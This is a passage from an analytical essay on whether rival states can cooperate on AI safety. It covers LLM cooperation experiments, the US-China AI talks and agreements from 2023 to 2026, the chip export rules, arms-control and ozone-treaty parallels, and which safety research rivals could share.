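Huynh and colleagues found both exploitation and fragility in groups that mixed models. In a group with five copies of Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5, and its generous partners covered the rest. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when one Qwen3-235B replaced a copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Gemini's copies contributed exactly their share, which left no surplus to make up the shortfall when one partner stopped contributing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to contribute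 slightly more than necessary, could absorb the same loss. A treaty on AI safety should probably also ask for somewhat more than the minimum, so that one late defection does not undo everyone else's effort.

The researchers then simulated what would happen if users copied the models that earned more. When the population was six, so that everyone played in the same group, the process favoured Qwen3-235B, because the player that gives least in a group earns most, even if this makes the group fail. At a risk of 90 percent, groups reached the target 47 percent of the time under this process, compared with 76 percent if the model was chosen at random. When a population of 30 played in changing groups of six, the process favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at risks of 50 and 90 percent, because its users were no longer competing only with members of their own group.

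This does not contradict Willis and colleagues, who found worse results when they enlarged the groups that had to cooperate. Huynh and colleagues kept the groups at six and enlarged the population that supplied the players. The leading AI states resemble the population of six, since they face the same few rivals every time. If each government judged AI delegates by whether they came out ahead of those rivals, it would tend to choose one that contributed too little, even when all the governments would be safer with more generous delegates.

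## What rival governments have agreed so far, and how well the models fit them

The leaders of the United States and China first discussed the dangers of AI in 2023. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed on several steps to avoid accidents, but they had not agreed to limit how capable their AI systems become or how fast they build them. Both governments have confirmed some of these steps, but only one has confirmed others.

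| Meeting | Outcome | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | A decision to hold talks on AI | Both |
| Geneva, May 2024 | One round of talks and no agreement | Both held the talks, but what went wrong is known only from people who attended |
| Peru, November 2024 | People, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Both |
| Beijing, May 2026 | An understanding to talk about AI risks | China's foreign ministry calls it a "consensus"; US officials had said they wanted a channel |
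| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Both |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Closer communication on AI safety | China |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A human must be involved in any major military operation | The United States |

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi Jinping had seemed convinced at Woodside that China and the United States needed an emergency line for AI. But the talks in Geneva went badly. According to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap.

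Each side had something the other wanted, so a skilled mediator might have looked for a trade of chips for safety commitments. The accounts of Geneva do not mention one. All the officials the newspaper names are American, and Chinese participants might explain the failure differently.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Neither government is known to have planned to let software launch its missiles, so the promise probably didn't require either to give up much. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would gain by breaking such a promise, but here neither had an obvious reason to. The agreement is good evidence that the two rivals can negotiate about AI, but weak evidence that they would accept a limit on something they wanted to do.

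### The incident channel

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration, which showed little interest until the spring of 2026, to continue the dialogue. Anthropic, an American AI company, then restricted access to Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm in both governments led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said in July it was willing to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI.

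After a September summit in Washington, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He said each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

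The channel commits each side to share information but does not restrict what it may build. It also relies on honest reporting. A government has good reason to report an accident that its rival would otherwise mistake for an attack, but much less reason to report one that its rival has not noticed.

### Shenzhen and the chip rule

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced new export controls on AI chips, which took effect on the day of the meeting. The law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a Chinese company with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The main aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting American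 computing power in third countries.

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account of the meeting, in which Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the chip rule.

The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military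 SI*.

Bessent's version covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it is vague. A human is "involved" whether a commander spends a day weighing the options or an officer approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that without clear limits, wartime pressure could lead commanders to rely on the machine.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an investor site's summary of other press reports, lists AI regulation among the topics. It also reports that China will require export licences for some robots from 29 December. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

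### How the five views read the record

The case that rivalry forces states to race starts with the chip rule. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with a longer lead can take more safety precautions, and the United States is trying to lengthen its lead without asking China to agree to anything. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates any talks. No step since 2023 has required either country to slow down.

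The timing gives some support to the view that shared danger makes restraint rational. The Trump administration ignored the dialogue for more than a year and returned to the subject after Mythos. The incident channel followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Tan's model predicts that such warning shots will not slow a race, and so far they have affected governments' discussions more than the systems being built. But the two countries were also repairing trade relations at the time, so fear of AI may not have been the only reason for the talks.

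The Geneva talks look like the case in which only one side is afraid. A delegation that seems unconcerned can ask for concessions in return for restraint, whether or not its lack of concern is sincere. Some American specialists think China cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about reaching AGI first, while others suspect it has a hidden AGI programme. If China expects a small advantage from winning and the United States expects a huge one, models in which both states value winning equally describe neither of them well.

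There is little sign so far that states are offering shared gains in exchange for restraint. Trump and Xi's earlier meetings in 2026 produced a plan to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but no similar offer on AI. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares knowledge and the laggard stops its research. The United States is instead withholding chips, and China has not agreed to stop anything. American companies may still sell China H200 chips under licence, but Bessent said that China was ordering few of them.

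The public record has the least evidence on AI as a tool for diplomacy. It contains no evidence that either government has used AI to find terms the other would accept. The incident channel addresses one danger raised by those who expect AI to make cooperation harder, that a government could mistake an accident for an attack.

### What earlier agreements had

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that damage the ozone layer, is often called the most successful environmental treaty. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer parallel to the rivalry over AI.

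| | What the parties shared | What they could check | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Harm to every country from a damaged ozone layer | Production, trade and gases in the air | Richer countries paid into a fund for poorer ones |
| US–Soviet arms control | The danger of nuclear war | Missiles visible to satellites, and later inspections | Each side bore its own costs |
| US–China steps on AI | The danger of accidents and misuse | Very little, since each side reports on itself | Nobody has offered to pay |

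The ozone problem was easier to solve than the AI one in ways the table does not show. An American government study estimated that the United States would gain from cutting ozone-depleting gases even if no other country did. Cutting them was therefore its best choice whatever others did, as in the "Safe Harmony" world of Roussel and colleagues. Companies could also sell substitutes for the gases, whereas a state that gives up a more capable AI system has no obvious replacement. Scientists could also detect cheating. In the 2010s they noticed emissions of one banned gas rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions later fell.

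Cold War arms control shows that enemies can cooperate to prevent accidents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both sides benefited and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. The case for the incident channel is similar.

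Limits on the weapons themselves proved harder to keep. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without an agreed successor (Hilotin, *'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has always refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear arms because its arsenal is much smaller. It could object to a limit on AI for the same reason, since a freeze that China and the United States both obeyed would preserve the American lead.

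### Who is the player?

The payoff tables treat each state as one player with one set of preferences, but the American government in 2026 does not seem to fit that description. Bessent leads on relations with China and helped create the AI dialogue. Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule that the Commerce Department issued. Bessent had also criticized Commerce for failing to blacklist a company suspected of helping to smuggle chips. On a single trip, Trump both rejected global regulation and said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good.

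A rival can misread a divided government, but it can also work with one faction against another. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Chinese officials see divisions in the administration behind the latest controls, which gives them a reason to stay close to Trump. But an agreement built on Xi's relationship with Trump may not outlast it. Trump's assurance to Xi that they would never have a problem applied only as long as the two of them were in charge, which illustrates the commitment problem.

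The repeated game can include this risk. Let h be the chance in each round that a new government in the rival state breaks the agreement, after which both race for ever. With a weight of 0.9 on the next round and the payoffs in the basic table, the gains over permanent racing are

restraint: (2 − 3h) / (1 − 0.9(1 − h))

cheating now: 4(1 − h).

Restraint is better only while h is below about 32 percent. Above that, a state that wants to cooperate does better by racing before its rival's politics change. If one round is a presidential term, this threshold is not very reassuring, because the American presidency changed party at each of the last three elections. A new party won't necessarily break an agreement, but it may neglect one, as happened to the AI dialogue in 2025.

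The Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 midterms, and leading Democrats want stricter controls on chip exports to China. One Democratic member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A Congress that pressed for both policies would support restraint at home but make an agreement with China harder to reach.

### When companies ask to slow down

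Private firms own most of the technology that governments would have to limit, and some of their leaders want a slower pace than the US government does. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match it, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. But in November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence, and urged researchers to leave the "default path".

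This is roughly the opposite of what *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies. The firms in its model count only their own lost profits, so a government that also counted the harm to its citizens should be more willing to slow down. One explanation is that the American government worries more about China than about which American company is ahead. Another is that the companies are themselves in a prisoner's dilemma and want a rule that also binds their competitors, which would explain why they promised to admit evaluators but not to slow down alone.

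The appeals are good evidence that firms and governments face different incentives. They are much weaker evidence that the firms would accept a real loss of income, since making an appeal requires little of a firm and common limits might benefit the companies already in the lead.

Firms and states are not always clearly separate, either. Trump confirmed in November that he and his officials had worked to bring Jensen Huang back as head of the chipmaker Nvidia after Huang resigned, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). A government that feels responsible for a company's share price may value chip sales for reasons that a model of national security does not include.

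Third countries also matter. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials fear the chips will reach China from there. In July China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). A limit that bound only the two leading powers could push computing into these countries. But if data centres there must identify their customers to get American chips, they will also collect some of the records that inspectors would need under a future agreement.

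### Safety work that rivals could share

American and Chinese AI researchers cooperate far more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that the two countries' researchers work together more than those of any other pair of countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

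Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research rivals could share without endangering themselves. They look for four dangers:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could reveal secrets. Testing whether a model can help to build biological or nuclear weapons requires knowledge that governments protect.
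- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both sides use.

One comparison of four research areas concludes that shared protocols and methods for verifying compliance may be especially suitable for cooperation. It does not claim to have found the best areas or examine how large the benefits would be.

Joint work on verification would also help with timing, because states need inspection devices they both trust before they can agree to a pause. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to check nuclear agreements in the Joint Verification Experiment, which made later agreements easier.

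Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the US-China dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). General advice on how to run a test would probably be safe to share. Sharing the questions used to test whether a model can help build weapons would be much riskier, because a rival could learn from them what its own weapons designers need to know.
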